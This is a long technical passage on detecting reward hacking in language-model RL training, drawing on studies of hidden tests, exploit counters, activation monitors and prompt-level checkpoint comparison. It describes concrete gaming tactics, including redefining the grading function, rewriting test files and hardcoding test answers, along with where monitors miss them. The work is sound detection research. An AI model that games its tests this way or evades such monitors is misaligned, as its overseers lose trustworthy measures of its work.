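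Some bad solutions passed both sets of tests. Three of Claude's heuristics passed because the problem's test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. On the nine faulty problems, hidden tests caught five reward hacks and missed three. Gemini edited the test script for one solution and, apparently while tidying up, deleted those for five others, but all six solutions were correct.

Most heuristics produced no gap because they also failed the visible tests. This hardly matters if the reward is all-or-nothing, since a failed solution gets no reward. But some training runs reward solutions in proportion to the tests they pass. A heuristic that passes eight of ten visible tests would get most of the reward, and a team that ran the hidden tests only on solutions that passed every visible test would miss it.

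Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added little to a GPT-5 judge that read the code. On the 145 problems, the judge wrongly flagged one solution as a hack and missed no hack they knew of. However, they only spot-checked the solutions that no detector had flagged, so they could have missed hacks among them.

### Choosing hidden tests that differ from the visible ones

EvilGenie's hidden tests were a random sample of the original test suite, so they were likely to have the same gaps. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests designed to differ in kind from the visible ones. For a database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test uses all three in one query. The written specification requires such combinations to work, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

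On these 30 tasks, which range from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap (visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate) grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table.

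Zhao and colleagues interpret any positive gap as gaming, which seems too strong. In many failures, each feature worked alone but failed to share data with the others, a mistake an honest programmer can make. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if part of the gap reflects a lack of skill.

The same idea works outside coding. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". A checker that only tests whether the rule labels the given trains correctly will also accept a list of those trains with their directions. A second check applies the same output to a logically equivalent puzzle, where a list of labels fails but a real rule still works. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, used such lists, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier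 errors, reports a training run that used only the first kind of check. True reward stopped improving at about step 250, and by step 500 the training reward exceeded it by 3.5 points out of 10.

### What a hidden-test gap proves

If the hidden tests are correct, a gap between the pass rates on the reward tests and the hidden tests means that some rewarded solutions are wrong. The starting model may already have had the same gap, so this does not prove that training made the policy exploit the tests.

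Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks, using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, as the reward. A second set of runs differed only in using a larger suite of about 105 tests per task. The small suite inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the rate at which wrong programs received reward stayed flat from the first few steps through step 400. The starting model already made the same errors. On held-out tasks, the policies trained on the small suite scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained on the large one.

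Zhang also audited all 2,821 rewarded solutions that had failed the larger suite and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Hidden tests can be faulty, so a team should check some of the failures before calling them hacks.

The change in the gap since the starting model is therefore more useful than the gap itself, but it can still mislead because the gap can grow when the policy solves more tasks. Suppose 10% of the solutions that pass the visible tests always fail a hidden one. If the visible pass rate rises from 50% to 80%, the gap grows from 5 points to 8, although passing solutions are no less reliable. The hidden-test failure rate among solutions that pass the visible tests is a better measure. In EvilGenie, that rate was 6 in 70 for Claude, 2 in 114 for Codex and 1 in 92 for Gemini.

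If this rate climbs well above the starting model's, training is favoring code that fits the visible tests and little else. A person then has to read the failing solutions to find out whether they contain hardcoded answers, shortcuts or ordinary bugs. A flat rate rules out only the exploits that the hidden tests can expose.

### Closing a known loophole

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes an open coding environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learns to replace the tests that grade it. The prompt includes the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, `run_tests()`. If the response defines a function with that name, the new definition replaces the real one, so an empty function is enough to pass. A pass receives a reward of 3.0 and code that compiles receives 0.5, so a successful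 hack receives the same reward as a correct solution.

In an earlier version of this environment, the starting model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. It learned to exploit the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it hacked in about 79% of responses to held-out problems, while a model trained without the loophole hacked in almost none.

Wong and colleagues sort responses into five classes:

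| Class | Replaces the test function | Passes its own tests | Passes the real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | – | yes |
| Incorrect | no | – | no |
| Correct, with attempted hack | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward hack | yes | yes | no |
| Failed hack | yes | no | – |

Running the real tests regardless of what the response defines closes the loophole. The resulting score measures what the policy can still solve, but it can hide how often the policy tries to cheat. In the earlier version, 79% of responses replaced the test function without solving the problem, another 14% did both, and the remaining 7% didn't try to replace it. Between 14% and 21% of all responses therefore passed the real tests, compared with about 12% for the starting model on these held-out problems. A team watching only this score would have seen no decline, although 93% of responses tried to replace the tests.

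The evaluation also changes the function's name to one of eleven alternatives, such as `verify_answer`. A policy that has only learned to write `run_tests` by rote would then fail to replace the function, while one that takes the name from the prompt can still replace it.

Wong and colleagues count a whole run as hacking at a given step if responses that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, or if the policy has degenerated, meaning that it solves less than half as many problems as the starting model (under about 6% here). These criteria are useful for comparing runs afterwards, but they detect hacking much later than a team would want during training. If 20% of the 256 responses in a step are correct (51 responses), the first criterion is met only when at least 52 others exploit the loophole.

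### Counting exploits directly

An exploit count can give that earlier notice if the program counts the right thing, but it can easily miss hacks. Among the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on arithmetic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model hacked in 96.3% of its final responses, always by rewriting the test file. A 3-billion-parameter model hacked in 60.7%, always by changing the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. A program that searched only for edited test files would have caught all of the larger model's hacks but none of the smaller model's. The researchers' separate check of the arithmetic caught both kinds because it identifies a hack by its result.

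Sampling settings also affect the count. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate dropped from 96.3% to 85.0% when it sampled words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. A team should keep these settings fixed between checkpoints.

Defining a hack by its result again risks counting honest errors as hacks. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable checker and one secure checker. In its *Investigating reward hacking*, the gap between the two scores rose slowly during RL, but many of the apparent hacks were honest, buggy programs that passed weak tests. It helps to record both the result and the method, as Wong and colleagues do. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known exploits into a task so that a program can detect their use with certainty. EleutherAI has also suggested adding such easily hacked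 problems to the evaluation set as "canaries".

### How many rollouts a rare exploit needs

An exploit can be spreading through a policy and still be absent from an evaluation. If the policy uses it in a share $p$ of responses, the probability that $n$ independent responses contain none is $(1-p)^n$. For an exploit in 1% of responses and an evaluation of 300, that is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

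or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if $n$ responses contain no exploit, the true rate is probably below $3/n$. A team needs about 3,000 clean responses to put it below 0.1%, and 30,000 for 0.01%.

The responses also have to come from enough different prompts. Suppose the exploit works on only 1% of prompts, and the policy always uses it there. With one response to each of 300 prompts, the chance of missing it is again 5%. Ten responses to each of 30 prompts also make 300 responses, but the chance of missing the exploit is then $0.99^{30}$, or 74%.

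Training rollouts are a much larger sample than the evaluation, and the team has already generated them. At its starting rate of 0.09%, Qwen3-4B would produce an attempted hack about once every four or five steps of 256 rollouts, while an evaluation of 300 responses would have a 76% chance of containing no attempts. An exploit counter should therefore run on every training rollout as well as on the evaluation.

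When hacks are this rare, the counter must produce almost no false positives. Across all their problems, including the faulty ones, Gabor and colleagues report a 1% false-positive rate and a 16.7% miss rate for the GPT-5 judge. If 10 of 10,000 rollouts were hacks, a judge with those rates would catch about 8 and wrongly flag about 100. A program that checks whether a response redefines a particular function is cheaper to run and far more exact.

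### Estimating exploits too rare to count

EleutherAI has tried to estimate exploit rates before the exploits are common enough to count, using *importance sampling*. The method makes a rare event happen more often, then corrects for the interference:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of exploits, leaving out any reasoning. This copy is the donor.
2. Let the donor reason about a problem and exploit it, and keep the first few words of its reasoning.
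3. Make the original model continue from those words, and check whether its solution is an exploit.
4. Weight each success by how likely the original model was to write that opening itself, compared with the donor.

For a set of problems $T$, with $m_t$ attempts on problem $t$, the estimated exploit rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{i=1}^{m_t} E_t(x_i)\,\frac{p(y_i \mid t)}{q(y_i \mid t)},$$

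where $y_i$ is the opening, $x_i$ is the completed response, and $E_t(x_i)$ is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise. The original model gives the opening probability $p$ and the donor gives it probability $q$. Suppose the donor writes each opening once in 100 tries and the original model once in 100,000, so the weight is 0.001. If 20% of the continued responses are exploits, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.001, or one exploit in 5,000 responses. Direct sampling would need about 15,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

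EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while fine-tuning it on one set of exploits. At each checkpoint, the team also generated many ordinary responses to measure how often the model used other exploits.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Measured ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00029 | 97,000 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0030 | 60 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0045 | 90,000 |
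| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 35 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.4 |

The last column is calculated from the rates. EleutherAI's own ratios for checkpoints 6 and 25 differ from these values by a factor of ten. The early estimates were far too low, and between checkpoints 6 and 15 the estimate fell a thousandfold while the real rate rose. By checkpoint 100 the estimate exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

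The early estimates failed because the openings came from a model that had set out to cheat, whereas most early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44, the share had fallen to 16.7% of 192 exploits. A team that searches the policy's reasoning for suspicious words will therefore miss many of the first exploits.

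Even so, EleutherAI found that the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints helped predict which exploit types would later exceed a 10% rate. Six of the 16 cases did. Ranking cases by slope placed a case that later exceeded 10% above one that didn't in 90% of pairs using checkpoints up to about step 6, and in all pairs using checkpoints up to about step 14. But eight of the ten cases that didn't exceed 10% came from models that had never trained on exploits, and distinguishing those from the six that did is much easier than predicting what one RL run will do. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, and the donor needed examples of the exploits it was meant to anticipate. A low estimate from this method is not evidence that a run is safe.

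### Internal activations compared with output checks

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token, might reveal reward hacking before its outputs do. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao make a version of this claim in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026). They fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to tell the two copies' activations apart. They also fine-tuned copies on mixtures of the two datasets, and the classifier's average score for these copies generally rose with the share of hacking examples.

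Wilhelm and colleagues use "earlier" to mean earlier within a single response, before the model has finished writing it. A warning at that point is useful for stopping a harmful answer, but a training team wants one at an earlier checkpoint, which the study didn't test. The signal was strongest near the start of the reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen. The study used GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers as the ground truth, so its accuracy figures can't show that monitoring activations catches hacks that a judge of the output would miss.

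A small experiment with the very small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B compared the two approaches more directly. The task was arithmetic, and the checker had a planted bug that made it accept one particular wrong answer, which the prompt contained as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model had stopped calculating and copied the hint every time. A classifier on its activations ranked hacked and honest responses correctly in 99.8% of pairs. Comparing the answer with the hint as plain text was right every time and took almost no compute. The classifier did little better than chance, at 56.5%, before the model had written its first token, when a warning would have been most valuable.

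The experiment then required the model to show several lines of working, so that a hack would have to look like honest arithmetic. The model never adopted the hack, and its true accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The experiment therefore did not test activations on a disguised exploit, where they might have had an advantage. It also used only one tiny model and one run per setting, so it is weak evidence against activation monitors in general. But where a program can recompute the answer or search for the exploit, a team has little reason to start with anything more complicated. Activations are more promising for tasks with no such check, though the claim that they give an earlier warning during training still needs to be tested on those tasks.

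## Comparing checkpoints prompt by prompt

The mean reference score on held-out prompts can rise while the policy gets worse on a minority of them. Reward hacking may well begin on a minority, because many exploits work only on certain kinds of question. Held-out evaluations usually report only the mean over a few hundred responses from each checkpoint, so a team can mistake early reward hacking for improvement.

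Suppose a team runs two checkpoints on the same ten prompts, and a judge from outside training scores the responses from 1 to 10.

| Prompt | Training reward | Reference score | Change in reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 5 → 6 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 4 → 6 | +2 |
| 3 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 6 → 7 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.40 → 0.70 | 5 → 7 | +2 |
| 5 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 6 → 7 | +1 |
| 6 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 4 → 5 | +1 |
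| 7 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 5 → 6 | +1 |
| 8 | 0.50 → 0.90 | 7 → 5 | −2 |
| 9 | 0.60 → 0.90 | 7 → 4 | −3 |
| 10 | 0.40 → 0.90 | 6 → 4 | −2 |
| Mean | 0.49 → 0.72 | 5.5 → 5.7 | +0.2 |

The mean reference score and mean training reward both rise, as they would in a healthy run. But on prompts 8 to 10, the reference score drops by 7 points in total while the training reward rises by 0.40 on average, compared with 0.16 on the other prompts. The mean reference score doesn't show this drop because the other seven prompts gain 9 points in total. If the policy later uses the same exploit on more prompts, that mean will fall too, but a team that compares the checkpoints prompt by prompt can see the problem now.

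The team can also take the responses whose training reward rose during RL and measure the share that an independent check rejects. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers tasks such as answering questions about charts, reports that in several settings the check rejected a larger share of these responses than of all responses. In those settings, bad answers accounted for more than their share of the reward gains.

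### Classifying each change by its direction

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compares checkpoints prompt by prompt, using stored responses and scores from small policies about the size of the 2019 model GPT-2. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Of its 12 training settings, eight used PPO or a variant of it, two trained directly on preference pairs, and two used ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The "aggressive" PPO setting had no KL penalty. The two UP-PPO settings also had none, but they penalised the policy where the reward model was uncertain.

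Abahana matched responses to the same 64 prompts across 30 pairs of checkpoints, giving 1,920 prompt-level changes. The reward model scored each response, and two judge models, one in the style of Anthropic's Claude and one in the style of OpenAI's models, each rated its helpfulness from 1 to 10. Each change is classified by the directions in which the reward and the first judge's score moved.

| Class | Training reward | First judge's score | Number of changes |
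|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | rises | rises | 100 |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls | 127 |
| Optimisation collapse | falls | falls | 99 |
| Proxy under-alignment | falls | rises | 122 |
| Conservative stagnation | about the same | about the same | 748 |
| Mixed or ambiguous | other combinations | other combinations | 724 |

"Optimisation collapse" here can mean a single answer that got worse by both measures, as well as the breakdown of a whole run. In proxy under-alignment, the judge rates the new answer higher but the reward model rates it lower. Abahana separately labels any change "evaluator gaming" if the two judges' scores move in opposite directions, whatever its class.

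Abahana also applied the same rules to the mean scores of 31 checkpoint pairs, including one without matched prompts, and compared the results with the prompt-level classes.

### What the averages missed

Across all settings, reward hacking made up 6.6% of prompt-level changes. It was most common under aggressive PPO, at 14.45% (37 of 256, 95% confidence interval 10.16% to 18.75%). The rates for the two UP-PPO settings were lower, at 11.33% and 10.94%, but the confidence intervals for the reductions include zero, so the study doesn't establish that the uncertainty penalty helped.

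In 3 of the 12 settings, the averages never showed reward hacking, although individual prompts did. In some other settings, the averages showed it at one point in the run but not at others where individual prompts did. Between steps 400 and 600 of aggressive PPO, the mean reward and the mean judge score both rose, but 7 of the 64 prompts met the definition of reward hacking. Between steps 600 and 1000, the mean reward fell and the mean judge score rose, which is the reverse of reward hacking, but 12 of the 64 prompts met the definition. In 16 of the 30 matched pairs, some prompts met the definition but the averages did not.

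Abahana also reports that in all 30 pairs, the most common prompt-level class differed from the class of the average. This is less striking than it sounds, because most individual changes are mixed or stagnant, while a mean over 64 prompts almost always moves at least slightly in one direction.

On a prompt about tax software, one UP-PPO policy named H&R Block and TurboTax at step 1000, but by step 1200 it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. On a prompt about a complaint of bias at work, two separately trained policies moved from a polite, sensible answer to a muddled one, again with a higher reward. The reward-hacking cases generally clustered on a subset of the prompts.

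In the tax example, the reward rose by only 0.18 and was still negative afterwards. The policy had drifted into nonsense that the reward model scored slightly higher, which is a weaker finding than an exploit that raises the reward a lot. The reward rises in both cases, so a team should record the size of each change as well as its sign.

### Prompts that get worse for other reasons

Before treating a falling score on one prompt as reward hacking, a team needs to know how many prompts get worse in ordinary training. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) calls an item that goes from wrong to right a *recovery* and one that goes from right to wrong a *regression*. With $R$ recoveries and $G$ regressions, the net change is $R - G$ and the *churn* is $R + G$. The paper studies automatic rewriting of a model's instructions, without RL. In one of its tests on 49 legal questions,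 8 items recovered and 9 regressed, so 17 outcomes changed but the net loss was only one item.

RL also produces churn when there is little or nothing to exploit. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that during RL, the policy often switched between right and wrong answers to the same competition mathematics question. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions by searching, and saved 100 checkpoints. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three of the 100. Some of that difference must be luck. If every checkpoint had a 5% chance of solving a given task, there would be an 88% chance that at least three of the 100 would solve it, even with no forgetting.

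When the checker is sound, a regression lowers both the training reward and the reference score, so it would not count as reward hacking under Abahana's rules. The comparison needs both scores for every prompt, because a list based only on falling reference scores would mix exploits with ordinary forgetting.

Judges also add noise. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts, then reran the same comparison. The average moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts, even with the judge's random sampling switched off. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled in the average. They don't cancel when prompts are compared individually, so a prompt-level comparison is far more sensitive to noise than the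 average.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same responses from 1 to 10, 50 times each. A single score had a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The difference between two such scores has a margin $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about ±1.7. Abahana used one score per response from each judge, so a one-point fall is weak evidence that an answer got worse. The falls of four and five points in the tax and workplace examples are well outside this margin.

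Abahana's own counts raise the same doubt. Both scores moved in 448 of the prompt-level changes, with the reward rising in 227 of them and the judge's score falling in 226. If the two directions were independent, about 115 changes (227 × 226 / 448) would fall into the reward-hacking class by chance, and 127 did. The opposite class, in which the reward falls and the judge's score rises, has 122. Many of the 127 answers may really have become worse, but the counts give only slight evidence that this was related to the rising reward.

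The count also depends on how large a change must be before it counts as a change. Abahana's main analysis accepts any nonzero difference.

| Minimum change | Reward hacking, single prompts | Reward hacking, averages |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 127 of 1,920 | 4 of 31 |
| 0.05 | 115 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 105 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 86 | 0 |

The judges' scores in the published examples are whole or half points, so a minimum change of 0.2 probably removes few changes in the judges' scores. It mainly removes cases where the reward barely changed, like the tax example. Filtering out judge noise would require either a minimum well above one point for the judge's score or several scores per response. Averaging four scores per response reduces the margin of error on a difference from about ±1.7 to ±0.8.

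A team can also measure the noise directly by sampling two sets of responses from one checkpoint, scoring both with the training scorer and the judge, and classifying the differences as if the sets came from different checkpoints. Both sets come from the same policy, so every apparent case of reward hacking is noise. If 5% of prompts look like reward hacking in this test and 6% do when the team compares two different checkpoints, there is little to investigate.

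Sampling each prompt several times helps for the same reason. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to Llama 3 and its successor Llama 3.1, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. Cacioli divided each question's change in accuracy by an estimate of its measurement error and called the change reliable if the ratio exceeded 1.96 in either direction. By that test, accuracy improved on 11.0% of questions and fell on 10.3%. Comparing only one answer per question from each model missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

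These figures need some caution because the method uses the same error estimate, 0.085, for every question. If the model gets a question right half the time, then with ten answers per version, chance alone gives the difference in accuracy between versions a standard deviation of about 0.22. Some of the "reliable" changes on such questions are therefore likely to be noise.

### When two judges disagree

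A second judge helps distinguish answers that got worse from answers that only one judge scored lower. The second judge's score rose in 15 of Abahana's 127 reward-hacking cases. Those are the weakest cases, so a team short of time can read them last. The strongest are those where both judges' scores fall sharply.

Disagreement looks far more common in the averages. The two judges' mean scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of the 31 pairs of checkpoints (45.2%), compared with 75 of the 1,920 prompt-level changes (3.9%). Chance alone would produce disagreement about half the time, so 45.2% suggests that the averages were moving almost at random relative to each other. The movements were also tiny, and only one of the 14 disagreements remained when Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.1 points. The term "evaluator gaming" is therefore misleading, because it applies whenever the two scores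 move in opposite directions, even if the policy isn't gaming anything.

Other work also finds that different judges disagree more than reruns of the same judge do. Yorke measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.763 between reruns of GPT-4.1, but only 0.435 to 0.549 among GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini moved the average score by 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. A team that switches judges mid-run may see no break in the average curve, but its prompt-level comparisons across the switch will be unreliable.

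Averaging two judges' scores reduces noise but can conceal a difference in what the judges value. In one of Abahana's examples, a user asks for a private address. The judges scored the earlier answer 5.5 and 1, and the later one 2 and 3. The average falls from 3.25 to 2.5, which looks like a modest decline, even though the judges disagreed about which answer was better. It makes sense to store each judge's score separately, as Abahana recommends, and to have a person read the prompts on which the judges disagree.

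Longer answers do not seem to explain the reward-hacking cases. The answers in those cases averaged 59.3 words, compared with 52.4 for the rest, but both groups had become shorter since the earlier checkpoint, by 3.9 words in the reward-hacking cases and 2.7 in the rest. The correlation between change in length and reward hacking was close to zero (−0.018). No human ratings were available to show which of the judges' verdicts were right.

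### Predicting which prompts will go wrong

Abahana also tested whether measurements at one checkpoint can predict reward hacking by the next. For example, to predict a change between steps 400 and 600, the predictor may use only measurements available at step 400: the reward, the two judges' scores and their disagreement, the reward model's uncertainty, KL divergence, response length, and measures of diversity and repetition.

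A logistic regression on these measurements reached an ROC-AUC of 0.821. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen reward-hacking case a higher risk than a randomly chosen other case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its recall was 0.789 and its precision was 0.167, so about one in six flagged changes was reward hacking, compared with about one in fifteen (6.6%) of all changes. These ratios are consistent with a test set containing 38 reward-hacking cases, in which the model flagged 180 changes, 30 of them correctly. It would then have flagged about 31% of all changes.

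Abahana presents the model as a way to decide which prompts deserve extra judge calls or human review, and its precision is too low for much else. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a similar ROC-AUC of 0.813 but caught only 10.5% of the cases at its default threshold. The paper's much higher scores, up to a perfect 1.000, come from models that were also given the changes in reward and judge score. The study defines reward hacking by those changes, so these scores show only that the code works.

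In the logistic regression, raising one measurement by one standard deviation while the others stay fixed multiplies the odds of reward hacking by $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is that measurement's coefficient.

| Measurement at the earlier checkpoint | Coefficient | Factor for the odds |
|---|---|---|
| First judge's score | +0.959 | 2.61 |
| Response length | +0.484 | 1.62 |
| Distinct-1 (share of words that are different) | +0.447 | 1.56 |
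| Training reward | −0.432 | 0.65 |
| 3-gram repetition (repeated three-word sequences) | −0.339 | 0.71 |
| Distinct-2 (unique bigram ratio) | −0.285 | 0.75 |
| KL divergence | −0.276 | 0.76 |
| Disagreement between the judges | −0.210 | 0.81 |
| Reward model's uncertainty | −0.163 | 0.85 |
| Second judge's score | −0.158 | 0.85 |

The three diversity measures overlap heavily. A text with more different words usually has more different word pairs and less repetition, so few real texts differ in only one of them. A regression containing several overlapping measures can split their joint effect into positive and negative parts almost arbitrarily, and a slightly different dataset could reverse the signs. The coefficients therefore don't show that a varied vocabulary encourages reward hacking, or that varied word pairs and repetition discourage it.

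The coefficients are more informative combined than separately. If distinct-1 and distinct-2 both rise by one standard deviation and repetition falls by one, the contributions add up to 0.447 − 0.285 + 0.339, or +0.501, which multiplies the odds by 1.65. The model therefore assigns higher risk to more varied answers, and a team that expected low diversity to precede reward hacking would have looked at the wrong prompts. This doesn't mean that variety causes the problem. A plausible explanation is that varied answers tend to be good ones, which have more room to get worse.

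The largest coefficient suggests the same explanation. A change counts as reward hacking only if the judge's score falls, and a score already near 1 can hardly fall. Likewise, a low reward has more room to rise. Noise strengthens the effect, since an answer that got a lucky 8 will probably score lower next time even if its quality stays the same. Cacioli's data show how strong this effect can be. Of the 187 analysed questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at least 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 and better on none. Of the 454 that Llama 3 answered correctly at most 20% of the time, Llama 3.1 did better on 163 and worse on none.

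The test may also overstate the model's performance. Abahana put the same share of reward-hacking cases into the training and test data but did not separate the prompts. Each prompt contributes up to 30 changes, so nearly every prompt in the test data would also be in the training data. Because reward hacking clustered on certain prompts, the regression could have learned to recognise those prompts by their typical length and vocabulary. A fairer test would keep all the changes for a prompt together, in either the training or the test data, and would hold out whole training runs. Until someone does this, 0.821 shows only how well the model separates cases within this one collection of runs, and its performance on a new collection remains unknown.

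Results from ordinary model updates also suggest that a warning model won't transfer easily. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to identify questions that an older model answered correctly and its successor got wrong. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, adding a measure of how far the update had shifted the probabilities of the answer's words helped more often. No signal was best for every task or every pair of models, and combining several rarely beat the best one. Their task was also easier than forecasting because they could examine the new model's output. A team that wants an early-warning model should fit it to its own runs and expect to refit it when the task changes.

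### Rare tool-use cases behind stable averages

The same problem affects training metrics other than the reference score. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes long runs that trained agents to use external tools, such as search or code execution. In these runs, the average loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence stayed stable while the policy's behavior after tool calls became steadily more extreme.

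Text returned by a tool can lead the policy to generate tokens that have a very low probability under the reference model. Many RL algorithms weight an update by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference probability, and the noise in the update grows with the square of that ratio. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the reference gives it 0.001, the ratio is 20 and its square is 400. As tool calls become more common during training, a few such tokens can dominate the updates.

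To find these tokens, Microsoft computed the absolute logarithm of the ratio for each token and tracked its 95th percentile separately for text before and after tool calls. The percentile grew after tool calls but held steady or fell in text-only contexts. An average over all tokens would barely change. For example, if 5% of tokens come after a tool call and their average log-ratio doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 while the rest stay at 0.10, the overall average rises only from 0.100 to 0.105.

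Microsoft's account is about training instability and lists reward hacking as a different kind of failure. It relies on a small reproduction meant to illustrate the pattern, not to establish exact thresholds. Its practice of splitting a metric by type of situation is useful for detecting reward hacking. A team with too few samples to trust results for single prompts can still plot the training reward and the reference score separately for prompts with and without tool calls, or for each subject area. Averaging over a group of 50 prompts removes much of the judge's noise, and an exploit that affects only that group will show up far more clearly in the group's mean than in the overall mean.

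## How the unique bigram ratio is computed

The unique bigram ratio, or distinct-2, was one of the measurements in Abahana's regression. A text that often repeats phrases gets a low value. Computing the ratio requires only counting, without a grader or second model. But people use the name for several slightly different calculations, and a team that mixes them up can see a false change between checkpoints.

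For one response, the steps are:

1. Split the text into tokens (whole words in the next example).
2. List every pair of adjacent tokens. A response of $n$ tokens has $n-1$ pairs.
3. Count the different pairs.
4. Divide that count by $n-1$.

The sentence "the answer is four because two plus two is four" has ten words and so nine pairs of adjacent words. Only "is four" occurs twice, which leaves eight distinct pairs and a ratio of 8/9, or 0.889. Order matters, so "two plus" and "plus two" are different pairs. The phrase "great answer" repeated five times also has ten words and nine pairs, but only two distinct pairs, "great answer" and "answer great". Its ratio is 2/9, or 0.222.

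Distinct-1 is the same calculation with single words, and distinct-3 uses three consecutive words. The first sentence has seven different words out of ten, so its distinct-1 is 0.7.

### Dividing by words or by pairs

Li, Galley and colleagues introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 in the 2016 paper *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. Chatbots at the time gave the same safe replies to almost anything. On film dialogue, four stock sentences such as "I don't know" made up 32% of one model's responses. To measure this repetition, Li and colleagues counted the different words (distinct-1) and word pairs (distinct-2) in the responses.

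They divided both counts by the total number of words, to avoid favoring long sentences. Most later descriptions of distinct-2 divide by the number of pairs instead. The developers of a later variant published code with a third convention on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. The code puts a start marker before each response, which adds one pair (the marker and the first word) and makes the number of pairs equal to the number of words.

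| Convention | "the answer is four …" | "great answer" five times |
|---|---|---|
| Different pairs ÷ pairs | 8/9 = 0.889 | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| Different pairs ÷ words | 8/10 = 0.800 | 2/10 = 0.200 |
| With a start marker | 9/10 = 0.900 | 3/10 = 0.300 |

The choice changes the ratio by at most 0.002 for a 500-token response, but it matters for very short responses. A one-word answer has no pairs, so the first convention gives 0/0, the second gives 0 and the third gives 1. If a policy learns to answer many prompts with just "Yes", the average ratio could rise or fall sharply depending on which convention the code uses. The calculations below divide by the number of pairs. A team using that convention should leave one-word responses out of the average and report how many there were.

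### One response or all of them together

A second choice is whether to compute the ratio within each response and average the results, or to pool the pairs from all responses and compute it once. Suppose the policy answers two prompts with the sentence about four. Each copy has a ratio of 0.889, so the per-response average is 0.889. The pool contains 18 pairs, of which eight are distinct, so the pooled ratio is 8/18, or 0.444.

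The per-response average measures repetition only within each response, so it is unaffected by the two answers being identical. The pooled ratio falls with repetition either within a response or across responses, so a low value doesn't show which kind occurred. The program has to list each response's pairs separately before pooling them. If it first joins the two copies into one text, it also counts "four the", a pair that neither response contains, and gets 9/19, or 0.474.

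Li and colleagues pooled the bigrams from all responses, though some public code that cites their paper computes the ratio for each response and averages the results. Pooled values are usually far lower. On Twitter conversations, the paper's standard model had a pooled distinct-2 of 0.107 and its most varied version had 0.270. These values aren't comparable with a per-response average of 0.9, and they don't mean that individual replies were repetitive, because common pairs such as "I have" recur constantly across thousands of short replies.

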